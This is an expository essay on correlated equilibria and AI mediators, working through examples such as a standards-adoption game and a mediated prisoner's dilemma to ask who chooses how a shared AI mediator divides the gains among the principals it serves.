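# Who chooses which correlated equilibrium a shared AI mediator implements

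## Correlated equilibria and why a game can have many

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium is a plan for a third party to coordinate decision-makers it cannot force. The third party draws a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each decision-maker which action to take. The plan is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. Traffic lights work roughly this way, and *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) uses them as a running example. A driver who sees red prefers to stop, because the driver on the crossing road probably sees green.

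An AI system can act as the third party when several people or organizations rely on it at once, as when two firms ask the same assistant which technical standard to adopt. Such a system is a mediator, and the people or organizations it serves are its principals. Its designer is whoever builds it and thereby decides how it picks among plans. Many games have many correlated equilibria, which divide the gains differently among the principals. The theory does not determine which of them a mediator should implement or who may choose.

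### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. Each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. The players choose at the same time, without seeing what the others do. When chance affects the outcome, each player cares about the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

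The usual notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player would gain by switching alone. A strategy may be pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning that the player randomizes independently of everyone else. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

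*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) opens with the game below, a variant of one by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Top-left and bottom-right are both Nash equilibria. Each has a total payoff of 6, with 5 going to one player and 1 to the other. In the only other Nash equilibrium, each player independently tosses a fair coin to choose a move, so all four cells, including (0, 0), are equally likely, and each player expects 2.5. The cell with the highest total, (4, 4), is not an equilibrium because Row could get 5 instead of 4 by switching to top, and Column could do the same by switching to right.

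The concept of Nash equilibrium also gives players little help in reaching an equilibrium. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) asked why any player should expect the others to play their parts, and found the question especially perplexing when a game has several equilibria. In this game, Row prefers the top-left equilibrium and Column prefers the bottom-right one. If each aims for their preferred equilibrium, Row chooses top, Column chooses right, and both get nothing.

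### Private advice

In a 1974 paper, Aumann proposed letting players base their actions on random signals that need not be independent of one another. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews that paper and the fifty years of work that followed.

A coin that both players can see is the simplest such signal. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, analyzes it for this same game. The players agree on top-left after heads and bottom-right after tails. Nothing binds them to the agreement, but neither gains by breaking it. After tails, for example, Row expects Column to play right, so Row would get 1 from bottom and 0 from top. Each player has an expected payoff of 3, so the split is now even, although the total is still 6.

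Private advice can raise the players' total payoff. Suppose a mediator has three cards, marked top-left, bottom-left and bottom-right, and draws one with equal probability. It tells Row only the first word and Column only the second. The outcomes (5, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 5) each have probability 1/3, so each player's expected payoff is 10/3. Whether the players will follow the advice depends on what each can infer from the word they hear.

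| Advice | What the player can infer | Payoff from following | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hears "top" | Column heard "left" | 5 | 4 |
| Row hears "bottom" | Column heard "left" or "right", equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Column hears "left" | Row heard "top" or "bottom", equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Column hears "right" | Row heard "bottom" | 5 | 4 |

No player gains by switching, so the plan is a correlated equilibrium. Two of the four comparisons are ties, so the plan has no slack. It also depends on secrecy. If Row could read the whole card and saw bottom-left, Row would play top and get 5. Row obeys "bottom" only because the card may be bottom-right, and then playing top would earn nothing.

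### The obedience constraints

The general definition turns each line of that table into an inequality. Let μ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a to player 1 and action b to player 2, and let u₁(a, b) be player 1's payoff when they play those actions. Then μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a that player 1 might hear and every alternative a′,

Σ μ(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summing over all actions b of player 2,

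and if the matching inequality holds for player 2. With more than two players, b stands for the actions of everybody else together. Each inequality is an obedience constraint. The square bracket holds what player 1 gains by obeying if the other player is doing b, and the sum weights these gains by how often a and b come up together. Strictly, a player who has just heard a should use conditional probabilities, which are the μ(a, b) divided by the overall chance of hearing a. That chance is the same positive number in every term, so multiplying it away changes nothing.

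Huang, Kline and Man (2025) point out in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* that the definition requires the players to know the distribution μ and the mediator never to garble a recommendation.

In Aumann's game, every gain or loss from obeying is exactly 1, so the four constraints reduce to comparisons between probabilities. Row obeys "bottom" only if bottom-right is at least as likely as bottom-left. Column obeys "left" only if top-left is at least as likely as bottom-left. The bottom-left outcome, (4, 4), therefore cannot be more likely than either top-left or bottom-right, so its probability is at most 1/3. The three cards give it exactly that probability. Since (4, 4) is the only cell with a total payoff above 6, no correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher expected total than 20/3.

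Ashlagi and colleagues measure what a mediator adds by the mediation value, which is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. Here it is 20/3 divided by 6, or 10/9. A mediator that could dictate actions would choose (4, 4) and reach 8, which is 6/5 of the most that advice alone can achieve. For games with two players and two actions each, they prove that the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. With one more player, or one more action for one of the players, it has no upper limit. They give a three-player game in which everyone gets zero in every Nash equilibrium, while a mediator who spreads the probability evenly over four outcomes gives the players very unequal expected payoffs of 3, 1 and 1/4.

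### Why there are so many

The obedience constraints are linear, meaning that the left-hand side of each is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. As a result, if μ and ν are correlated equilibria, so is a mixture that uses μ with probability λ and ν otherwise. The left-hand side of each constraint for the mixture is λ times its value under μ plus (1 − λ) times its value under ν. Neither value is negative, so the sum is not negative either. Intuitively, a player who would follow the advice under either plan has no reason to disobey when unsure which one is in use.

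Every mixture of two correlated equilibria is therefore also a correlated equilibrium, so a game with two of them has infinitely many. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, as Aumann notes, and so is every mixture of Nash equilibria. But a mixture of Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. The public coin toss above mixes two Nash equilibria, and the players could not reproduce it by randomizing independently, because if Row sometimes plays top and sometimes bottom, and Column sometimes plays left and sometimes right, they will sometimes land on top-right, which the coin toss never produces.

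Linearity also makes the set easy to search. A linear program, which computers solve routinely, can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the highest value of any other weighted sum of payoffs. Computing a Nash equilibrium is much harder in general. A mediator can therefore search the whole set and choose the equilibrium that best meets a given objective, which players would find difficult in practice without help.

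Some games have only one correlated equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has an action that gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so neither will ever follow advice to choose differently. *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) describes the two-by-two games in which neither player is ever exactly indifferent between two actions, given the other's action. Each of these games has either a single correlated equilibrium or a three-dimensional set of them, shaped like two pyramids joined at a triangular base. Three dimensions is the maximum because a two-by-two game has four outcomes, and the probabilities of three determine the fourth. Larger games can have far more intricate sets, such as the eight-dimensional one with 79 corners that the paper gives for a game with two players and three actions each.

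### The standards game

A small game of the solid kind shows why the choice of equilibrium matters. Firms A and B must each adopt standard X or standard Y. Their products work together only if they adopt the same one, and A gains much more from X than B does.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which uses them for an asymmetric version of the textbook game Bach or Stravinsky. In the symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin gives both players the same expected payoff and looks like the obvious solution. Because the standards game is asymmetric, it has no such obvious solution.

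Write μ(XY) for the probability that the mediator recommends X to A and Y to B, and likewise for the other three pairs. The obedience constraints are:

- A hears X: 4μ(XX) − 2μ(XY) ≥ 0
- A hears Y: 2μ(YY) − 4μ(YX) ≥ 0
- B hears X: μ(XX) − 2μ(YX) ≥ 0
- B hears Y: 2μ(YY) − μ(XY) ≥ 0

Now suppose the mediator always recommends the same standard to both firms, X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. The terms for mismatched recommendations are then zero, and the constraints become 4p ≥ 0, 2(1 − p) ≥ 0, p ≥ 0 and 2(1 − p) ≥ 0. All four hold for every p from 0 to 1. The advice need not be private, since a firm that knows the other is about to adopt X wants to adopt X as well. For a single decision, p is the probability that the mediator recommends A's preferred standard. If the firms return to the mediator for many such decisions, p is roughly the share in which it does so.

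Without a mediator, the firms might still settle on X or Y, since each is a pure Nash equilibrium, or they might end up in the mixed equilibrium. B is willing to randomize only if X and Y pay it equally, which happens when A plays X with probability 2/3 (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2). A is willing to randomize only if B plays X with probability 1/3 (1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2). The firms then fail to match five times in nine, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, which is less than each would get under any p.

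Ashlagi and colleagues give a formula, due to Peeters and Potters, for the corners of the equilibrium set in games of this type. For the standards game it gives five corners, and every correlated equilibrium of that game is a mixture of them.

| Corner | μ(XX) | μ(XY) | μ(YX) | μ(YY) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both adopt Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
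| Independent mixing | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Mismatch only with A on X | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Mismatch only with A on Y | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 12/5 | 6/5 |

Plotted as payoffs, with A's on one axis and B's on the other, these equilibria fill a triangle with corners at (4, 1), (2, 2) and (4/3, 2/3). Most of the triangle is of no interest to either firm. An outcome is efficient if no other available outcome is better for one principal and worse for none, and any plan that sometimes mismatches the firms fails this test. The mediator could move the mismatched probability onto XX and YY and leave both firms better off. What remains is one edge of the triangle, the straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1), where the payoffs are

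A: 2 + 2p  B: 2 − p.

Along this line, each firm gains only if the other loses. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.2 to A's expected payoff and takes 0.1 from B's. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of game a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several efficient equilibria and the principals' preferences over them conflict.

The mediation value of the standards game is exactly 1, because the highest total, 5, comes from both firms adopting X, which is already a Nash equilibrium. By that measure a mediator adds nothing here, but the measure compares it with the best the firms could do alone. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that using the best Nash equilibrium as the benchmark is a matter of taste. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, which has a total of 2, the mediator could do two and a half times as well. It gives the two firms a way to avoid the mismatch, but to do so it must also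 choose some p.

### What could narrow the choice

Aumann's 1987 paper shows that players' actions follow the distribution of some correlated equilibrium if the players start from the same probabilities, differ only in what they have since learned, and have common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise among such players. These conditions therefore ensure that the firms play a correlated equilibrium, but they don't determine which one, because every equilibrium p is consistent with them.

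A stricter test of stability does not narrow the choice in the standards game either. Huang and colleagues propose keeping only the equilibria in which the mediator's advice would still be worth following if the mediator occasionally made mistakes, provided the mistakes were rare enough. This rules out many equilibria in some games but none in the standards game, where obeying is better by a clear margin. When both firms are advised to choose X, disobeying loses firm A 4 and firm B 1. When both are advised to choose Y, disobeying loses either firm 2. A small risk of error cannot outweigh these losses.

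The constraints also include no comparison between one firm's gains and the other's. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the set of correlated equilibria, so the same plans would be stable if all of B's payoffs were ten times larger.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the values of p differ more in practice than in theory. Most people in the experiments that Forges and Ray survey follow a mediator's advice when it forms a correlated equilibrium. In one of these studies, by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 75% of such recommendations and only 53% of those that did not form an equilibrium. In games close to this one, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal found that people follow advice less often as the payoffs become more unequal and as they lose less by disobeying. Both conditions hold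 for B when the advice is X, because B gets 1 to A's 4 and would lose only 1 by disobeying. A mediator with p near 1 might therefore meet more resistance from B than the constraints imply, at least if it can only recommend and does not act on the firms' behalf. This is a reason for caution about values of p near 1, but the evidence comes from people playing for small stakes in a laboratory and does not single out a value.

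So something outside the game has to determine p. A designer can write a rule for it into the mediator, or training can produce a value that no one considered. Either way, it is in both firms' interest to comply, even though A would prefer p to be 1 and B would prefer it to be 0.

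## How a mediator works by recommending or by acting for the players

In the standards game, advice is enough, because each firm wants to match the other. In some other games, each player does better by ignoring any advice that would help them both, and a mediator is useful only if the players let it act for them. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, describe a scale of power that runs from an authority that can only propose a plan in public, to a mediator that privately recommends an action to each player, to a mediator that chooses actions for any players who delegate to it, to a dictator. Neither mediator can force anyone to take part.

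### A game that advice cannot improve

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two principals chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that both start with 1, and that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The payoffs are then:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true of B. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

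Now add a mediator that can only recommend, and write C for cooperating and D for defecting. When A hears "cooperate", the obedience constraint is

μ(CC) × (2 − 3) + μ(CD) × (0 − 1) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is −μ(CC) − μ(CD). Probabilities cannot be negative, so the constraint holds only if both are zero. B's constraint likewise forces μ(CC) and μ(DC) to be zero, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

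For this reason, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave recommendations out of their comparison in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that tests language models in dilemmas with these and other payoffs. They add that nonbinding talk before the game and letting one player commit to an action first also fail.

### Acting for those who delegate

Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes a solution that he developed with Dov Monderer. The mediator offers to act for the players under a rule that it announces in advance. If both delegate, it cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, it defects on behalf of that one. Anyone may refuse, but a player who delegates has to accept the action that the rule prescribes. Delegating thus becomes a third option:

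| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A expects B to delegate. A then gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting no longer gives A 3, because the mediator defects for B if A doesn't delegate. B faces the same choice, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game. Without the mediator, neither player could make their cooperation depend on the other's, because they choose at the same time.

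If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, so delegating is at least as good for A as defecting in every column of the table, and better in the last. Tennenholtz also points out that the players cannot both gain by abandoning the mediator together, since no outcome gives both more than mutual cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If A is certain that B will defect, A gets 1 from either defecting or delegating, so A gains nothing by switching. But even a small chance that B will delegate makes delegating better for A.

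The threat works only if the players know the rule beforehand and believe the mediator will follow it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace of AI agents in which each agent sees what the mediator will do if one agent delegates and if two do, before deciding whether to hand over a trade. The agents' instructions also mention that a mediator that cancels the trade when only one side delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage use.

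A mediator that acts for the players can do everything that one that only recommends can. Suppose a plan is a correlated equilibrium and player A refuses to delegate. The mediator can still play B's part of the plan unchanged. Since A could not gain by disobeying the advice after hearing it, A cannot gain by acting without hearing it.

A mediator that acts for the players can sometimes achieve a much lower total cost than one that only recommends. Davis and colleagues give an example with n computing jobs, each with its own owner, and two machines. The first machine costs its users nothing unless all n jobs run on it, in which case each owner pays 1. The second always costs slightly more than 1. Every owner prefers the first machine whatever the others do, so the only correlated equilibrium puts all the jobs there, at a total cost of n. A delegated mediator can instead pick one job at random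 for the second machine, which brings the total down to just over 1. If an owner refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the first machine, and the owner who refused pays at least 1. But Davis and colleagues also find cases in which delegation does no better than the best Nash equilibrium, when jobs differ in size and costs rise unevenly with load.

### Cooperation on unequal terms

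In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator does not have to cooperate for both players every time. Suppose it keeps the same threat but, when both delegate, draws the pair of actions from some distribution μ. A player who refuses can get at most 1. Both are therefore willing to delegate as long as

Σ μ(a, b) × u_A(a, b) ≥ 1 and Σ μ(a, b) × u_B(a, b) ≥ 1,

summing over all four pairs of actions. The mediator can implement any mixture that gives each principal an expected payoff of at least 1.

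In one such mixture, both players cooperate half the time, and A defects while B cooperates the other half. A's expected payoff is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and B's is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so B is indifferent between delegating and refusing. If the mediator has A defect 49% of the time instead of 50%, the payoffs are 2.49 and 1.02, and B strictly prefers to delegate when A does. The earlier argument for delegating still applies to B, who loses nothing by delegating if A refuses and gains a little if A delegates.

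More generally, let q be the probability that A defects while B cooperates, with mutual cooperation the rest of the time. The payoffs are

A: 2 + q  B: 2 − 2q,

for any q from 0 to 1/2. A mirror-image family of plans favors B. All of these plans are efficient, and each gives both players at least what they would get by defecting. A mediator that gets the players out of the dilemma therefore also determines how they share what they gain. The same is true of the computing jobs. Davis and colleagues give every job the same chance of going to the second machine, but if that machine costs 1.01, an owner would still agree to delegate with a 99% chance of being the one who pays.

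Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, prove a general result of this kind for two-player games in which each player's commitment can depend on the other's. The payoffs from any mixture of outcomes are attainable in equilibrium if each player gets at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that amount is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does.

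Mutual defection is the only one of these plans that is a correlated equilibrium of the original game. In the plan with payoffs of 2.5 and 1, for example, B always cooperates, but B would defect if the mediator only recommended cooperating. The plans are equilibria of the enlarged game, where players can also delegate. A mediator that recommends must satisfy an obedience constraint for every piece of advice it might give, whereas one that acts for the players must satisfy only one condition per player, which applies before the draw and concerns the average over all draws.

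The question of which plan to select remains. Like the obedience constraints, the two conditions are linear in the probabilities, so there are again infinitely many acceptable plans, and switching from one efficient plan to another helps one principal at the other's expense.

In the standards game, delegation adds no new efficient splits. Every p from 0 to 1 is already available through advice, and no pair of actions has payoffs above the line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Delegation does change when B can object. If B only receives advice, it can still refuse after hearing "X", but if it delegates, it would have to object to a high p before the draw.

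### The Pareto Mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying out the threat does not hurt the mediator's remaining client, because defecting is the best response to someone who has refused to delegate. In other games, punishing a player who refuses can hurt the players who did delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a restaurant booking platform. If one diner insists on choosing a restaurant, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to the same restaurant, so most of them don't get a table.

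Their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, makes no threats. Its name comes from the term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. It works as follows:

1. Each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it.
2. The mediator works out what each player would get if everyone carried out the action they submitted.
3. It keeps the actions of those who did not delegate and searches for new actions for those who did. It considers only combinations that give every delegator at least as much as in step 2.
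4. From these it picks the combination that is best by some measure of the delegators' welfare.

If fewer than two players delegate, the mediator changes nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players submit "defect" and delegate. Step 2 gives each player a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players more, so the mediator chooses it. Neither player can gain by withdrawing, because the payoff would return to 1. Submitting "cooperate" wouldn't help either, because the other player's guaranteed payoff would then be 3 and the mediator would have to leave the exploitation in place.

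McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player games, submitting an action and delegating is never worse than taking that action directly. This can fail with more players. They also find that simulated players who learn by trial and error learn to delegate to the Pareto Mediator much more readily than to the punishing one. In one game, two agents gather apples but must also clean a river for the apples to grow. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because early on an agent that delegated usually had a partner that had not, and both then did badly.

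Voluntary participation also limits the damage when the mediator misjudges what people want. In simulated restaurant bookings based on Yelp ratings, diners had strong tastes that the platform could not see. The Pareto Mediator achieved a much higher total payoff than a central planner that assigned everyone a table, because diners could refuse the mediator's bad assignments.

The guarantee in step 3 gives each delegator a minimum payoff, and the welfare measure in step 4 determines how anything above it is divided. McAleer and colleagues use the sum of payoffs but say that any other measure would work. In the standards game, the choice of measure decides the outcome. The table gives the payoffs when both firms delegate, first if the mediator maximizes the total and then if it maximizes the lower of the two payoffs.

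| Actions submitted by A and B | Payoffs without the mediator | Maximizing the total | Maximizing the lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and X | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Y and Y | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| X and Y | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Y and X | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator maximizes the total payoff, firm A can get 4 by submitting X, whichever standard B submits. B can only avoid this by refusing to delegate and risking a mismatch. If the mediator maximizes the lower payoff, B can get 2 by submitting Y, whatever A submits. When both firms delegate, the only pure equilibrium payoffs are (4, 1) under the first measure and (2, 2) under the second. Both versions guarantee that no delegator will end up worse off. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding gap for mediators that only recommend, since it remains an open question which correlated equilibrium to suggest when a game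 has several.

### Mediators that shape which AI agents people deploy

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue for mediation at an earlier stage, when companies and other stakeholders decide which AI agents to deploy. Each player in their game chooses a model, its instructions and its tools, and the payoffs depend on how the resulting agents fare against one another.

The mediator in this proposal can control which options are available, what payments the stakeholders receive, what advice they hear, or what information they have, but it does not act for anyone. The examples assume that it knows everyone's payoffs, and the paper lists doing without that knowledge as a problem for future research. When the mediator works by controlling information, it also observes something hidden from the stakeholders, such as what a platform's users prefer. By default it maximizes the sum of payoffs,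 but the paper allows other aims, including fairness.

In one of the paper's examples, two stakeholders deploy agents to bargain over a contract, and the second can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Without mediation, each stakeholder gets 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second stakeholder would be slightly better off without the mediator.

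In another example, which resembles the standards game, two stakeholders must choose the same communication format for their agents. They get (5, 3) if both use ordinary language, (3, 5) if both use a structured format, and −2 each if the formats differ. The mediator promises the first stakeholder a bonus worth 6 for using ordinary language while the other uses the structured format. Ordinary language is then the first stakeholder's best choice whatever the second does, and the second does best to match it. The result is (5, 3), and the mediator never has to pay the bonus. By symmetry, a similar promise to the second stakeholder would produce (3, 5). Both outcomes total 8, so maximizing the total does not determine which promise the mediator should make.

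The paper proposes that an advising mediator flip a fair coin, which gives each stakeholder an expected payoff of 4. In the standards game, a fair coin would give expected payoffs of 3 to A and 1.5 to B.

The paper acknowledges that mediation can leave a stakeholder worse off, and it suggests either requiring that nobody lose or penalizing plans that impose large losses. Requiring that nobody lose would rule out the ban on the price tool, but it would not settle the choice between (5, 3) and (3, 5) if the players would otherwise fail to coordinate.

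### Language models as trusted third parties

A mediator often needs information that the principals would rather not show each other, such as how much each would gain from a deal. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that a capable language model could receive such information and return only an agreed result. Their simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks which number is larger, the input format, and a filter that lets through only the words "first" and "second". Cryptography can already solve that problem, but the proposal is meant for tasks too loosely defined for cryptography, which could include negotiations in ordinary language.

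The principals would have to trust that the model can do the task, favors none of them, and retains nothing from one use to the next, since otherwise it could leak their information or treat them differently because of past dealings. The surrounding system must control what goes in and out, and the principals need a way to verify that the agreed model and prompt are the ones running. They also need a host they regard as impartial. Shumailov and colleagues say there is no established standard for who that should be, and *The Price of Mediation* (2014) warns that mediators in general may be inept or self-interested.

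Shumailov and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as weaker than those of cryptography. A cryptographic proof concerns a precisely defined function, whereas a request in ordinary language may not correspond to one. Suppose the two firms ask a model to choose a standard that is "fair to both" and filter out every answer except X and Y. The filter allows any p, so the model's interpretation of "fair" determines the split. The firms could agree on p themselves and write it into the prompt, but then they would have solved the selection problem before involving the model. They would also do well to have ordinary software make the random draw. Tewolde and colleagues had language models state probabilities and did the sampling separately, because models have known problems with randomizing.

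### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

If a mediator would only make recommendations, the players may not need one. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) show in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that two players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by exchanging messages before the game. They assume that the players have limited computing power and that secure two-party protocols exist. If the players had unlimited computing power, conversation between them could produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

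For many games, the protocol starts from a list of action pairs that both players know. It selects one pair at random so that each player learns only their own action. For the plan with three cards in Aumann's game, the list would be top-left, bottom-left and bottom-right. For the standards game with p = 0.4, it could contain (X, X) twice and (Y, Y) three times. The plan for the standards game needs no secrecy, so a simpler protocol for tossing a coin at a distance is enough.

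The players have to supply the list. A list with (X, X) four times and (Y, Y) once would work just as well, but it would raise A's expected payoff from 2.8 to 3.6 and lower B's from 1.6 to 1.2. The theorem covers every correlated equilibrium, so it gives no reason to prefer one. With the protocol, the firms don't need to trust anyone to make the draw honestly, but they still have to agree on p.

*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) shows that for some two-player games, every cryptographic protocol that does the mediator's job relies on empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Dodis and colleagues also stress that cryptography cannot force anyone to behave honestly in the game itself. Even a player caught cheating can still choose whichever action has the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that action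 is to defect, so two principals who want to cooperate need something that can bind them to their actions and a plan for it to carry out.

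## Whether choosing the equilibrium gives the designer power

In the standards game, whoever sets p decides how the two firms share the gain from coordinating. The case for calling this power rests on four claims:

1. Many equilibria are available, and they divide the gains differently.
2. Each principal follows the mediator because it expects the others to follow.
3. The designer sets the selection rule, on purpose or by default, since a language model may apply a rule that nobody asked for.
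4. A principal who leaves the mediator does worse than one who stays.

If all four hold, the designer controls the division without coercing or deceiving anyone. The designer doesn't need threats, because obeying is already each principal's best choice. The designer doesn't need to hide the odds either. At p = 0.9, firm B would lose by ignoring the advice even if it knew the exact odds and resented them.

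### An arbitrator whose word comes true

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, develops this into an account of political authority. His account starts with two people who both want an asset that each can reach. In Myerson's notes on the article, the asset is worth 9, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1.

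| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **Player 1 defers** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one player claims and the other defers. In the third equilibrium, each claims with probability 9/10. A player who claims then gains 9 with probability 1/10 and loses 1 with probability 9/10, so the expected loss from conflict cancels the expected gain from the asset.

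When two people can claim the same thing, the payoffs alone do not determine who should claim it. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* gives the example of a taxi passenger who drops the $20 fare on the ground between herself and the driver. Both expect the driver to take it. If a pedestrian who had not ridden in the taxi dropped $20 in front of the same driver, both would expect the pedestrian to take it, even though the options and payoffs from then on are the same. Their shared idea of who owns the money determines which equilibrium they play, even if neither cares about justice.

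Where no such idea exists, the two can ask a friend to arbitrate. Suppose the friend says that player 1 should claim. Player 2 now expects player 1 to claim, and defers, because player 2 would lose 1 in a fight by claiming and lose nothing by deferring. Player 1 expects player 2 to defer, and claims. Both players do what the friend said because each expects the other to, although the friend cannot punish or reward either.

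A friend who wants to be fair can toss a coin, which gives each player an expected payoff of 4.5 before the toss. Afterwards the loser has 0 and would like a second toss or a different arbitrator. If the loser can get either, the first toss doesn't settle the matter. The players therefore need a shared understanding of who has jurisdiction and when the decision is final. Myerson suggests that oracles met this need in some societies, because nobody can appeal beyond a god, and people could believe that the god would not answer the same question twice.

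An AI mediator that makes a new draw whenever a firm asks has the same defect. Suppose p = 0.5, firm A acts on the first answer, and firm B keeps asking until it gets Y. The firms' actions then mismatch half the time. The mediator has to make one draw for both firms and use it for every answer.

Myerson extends the mechanism to an island whose inhabitants meet in random pairs each day and play the game. If they agree on who their leader is, the leader can announce each morning who should claim in every encounter, and everyone does best to comply. Almost any way of choosing the leader works, such as picking the tallest islander or the winner of a chess tournament. The instructions need not be fair, and in some equilibria a bully or an upper class always claims while everybody else gives way.

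Laboratory evidence suggests that people follow such announcements. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had groups of 10 to 14 people play a similar game for money, with a new partner in each round. If both players were cautious, each got $1. If only one was aggressive, that player got $2 and the other got nothing. If both were aggressive, each lost $1. In one version, the experimenter first spun a spinner that pointed to one of the two pure equilibria, and told everyone that they were free to ignore it. In others, a participant acting as leader recommended an equilibrium.

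All these messages tended to produce the outcome they pointed to, even though the disfavored player got nothing by complying. A leader had significantly more influence than the spinner only if the experimenters had selected the leader by merit. So a mediator can be effective without much standing, though some helps.

A designer also cannot avoid the role of leader by taking the selection rule from a textbook. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked for years on a rule that would pick a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Myerson remarks that if someone tried to make people play the equilibria this rule selects, the players might see the attempt as a claim to authority over them.

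### When the arbitrator has a stake

Deciding who may claim an asset amounts to assigning property rights, and Myerson observes that this can be profitable for the arbitrator. The leader on the island can favor themselves in their own encounters and use the proceeds to reward the people who supported their rise.

Myerson's notes include Herodotus's story of Deioces, a Mede who wanted power. He earned a reputation for fair judgments, until people from many villages would take their disputes to nobody else. Then he refused to judge any more. Robbery and lawlessness grew, and the Medes met and made him their king. He demanded a palace and a bodyguard, and went on judging strictly by the rules. He did not need to give dishonest verdicts to gain power, because the Medes fared so badly without his judgments.

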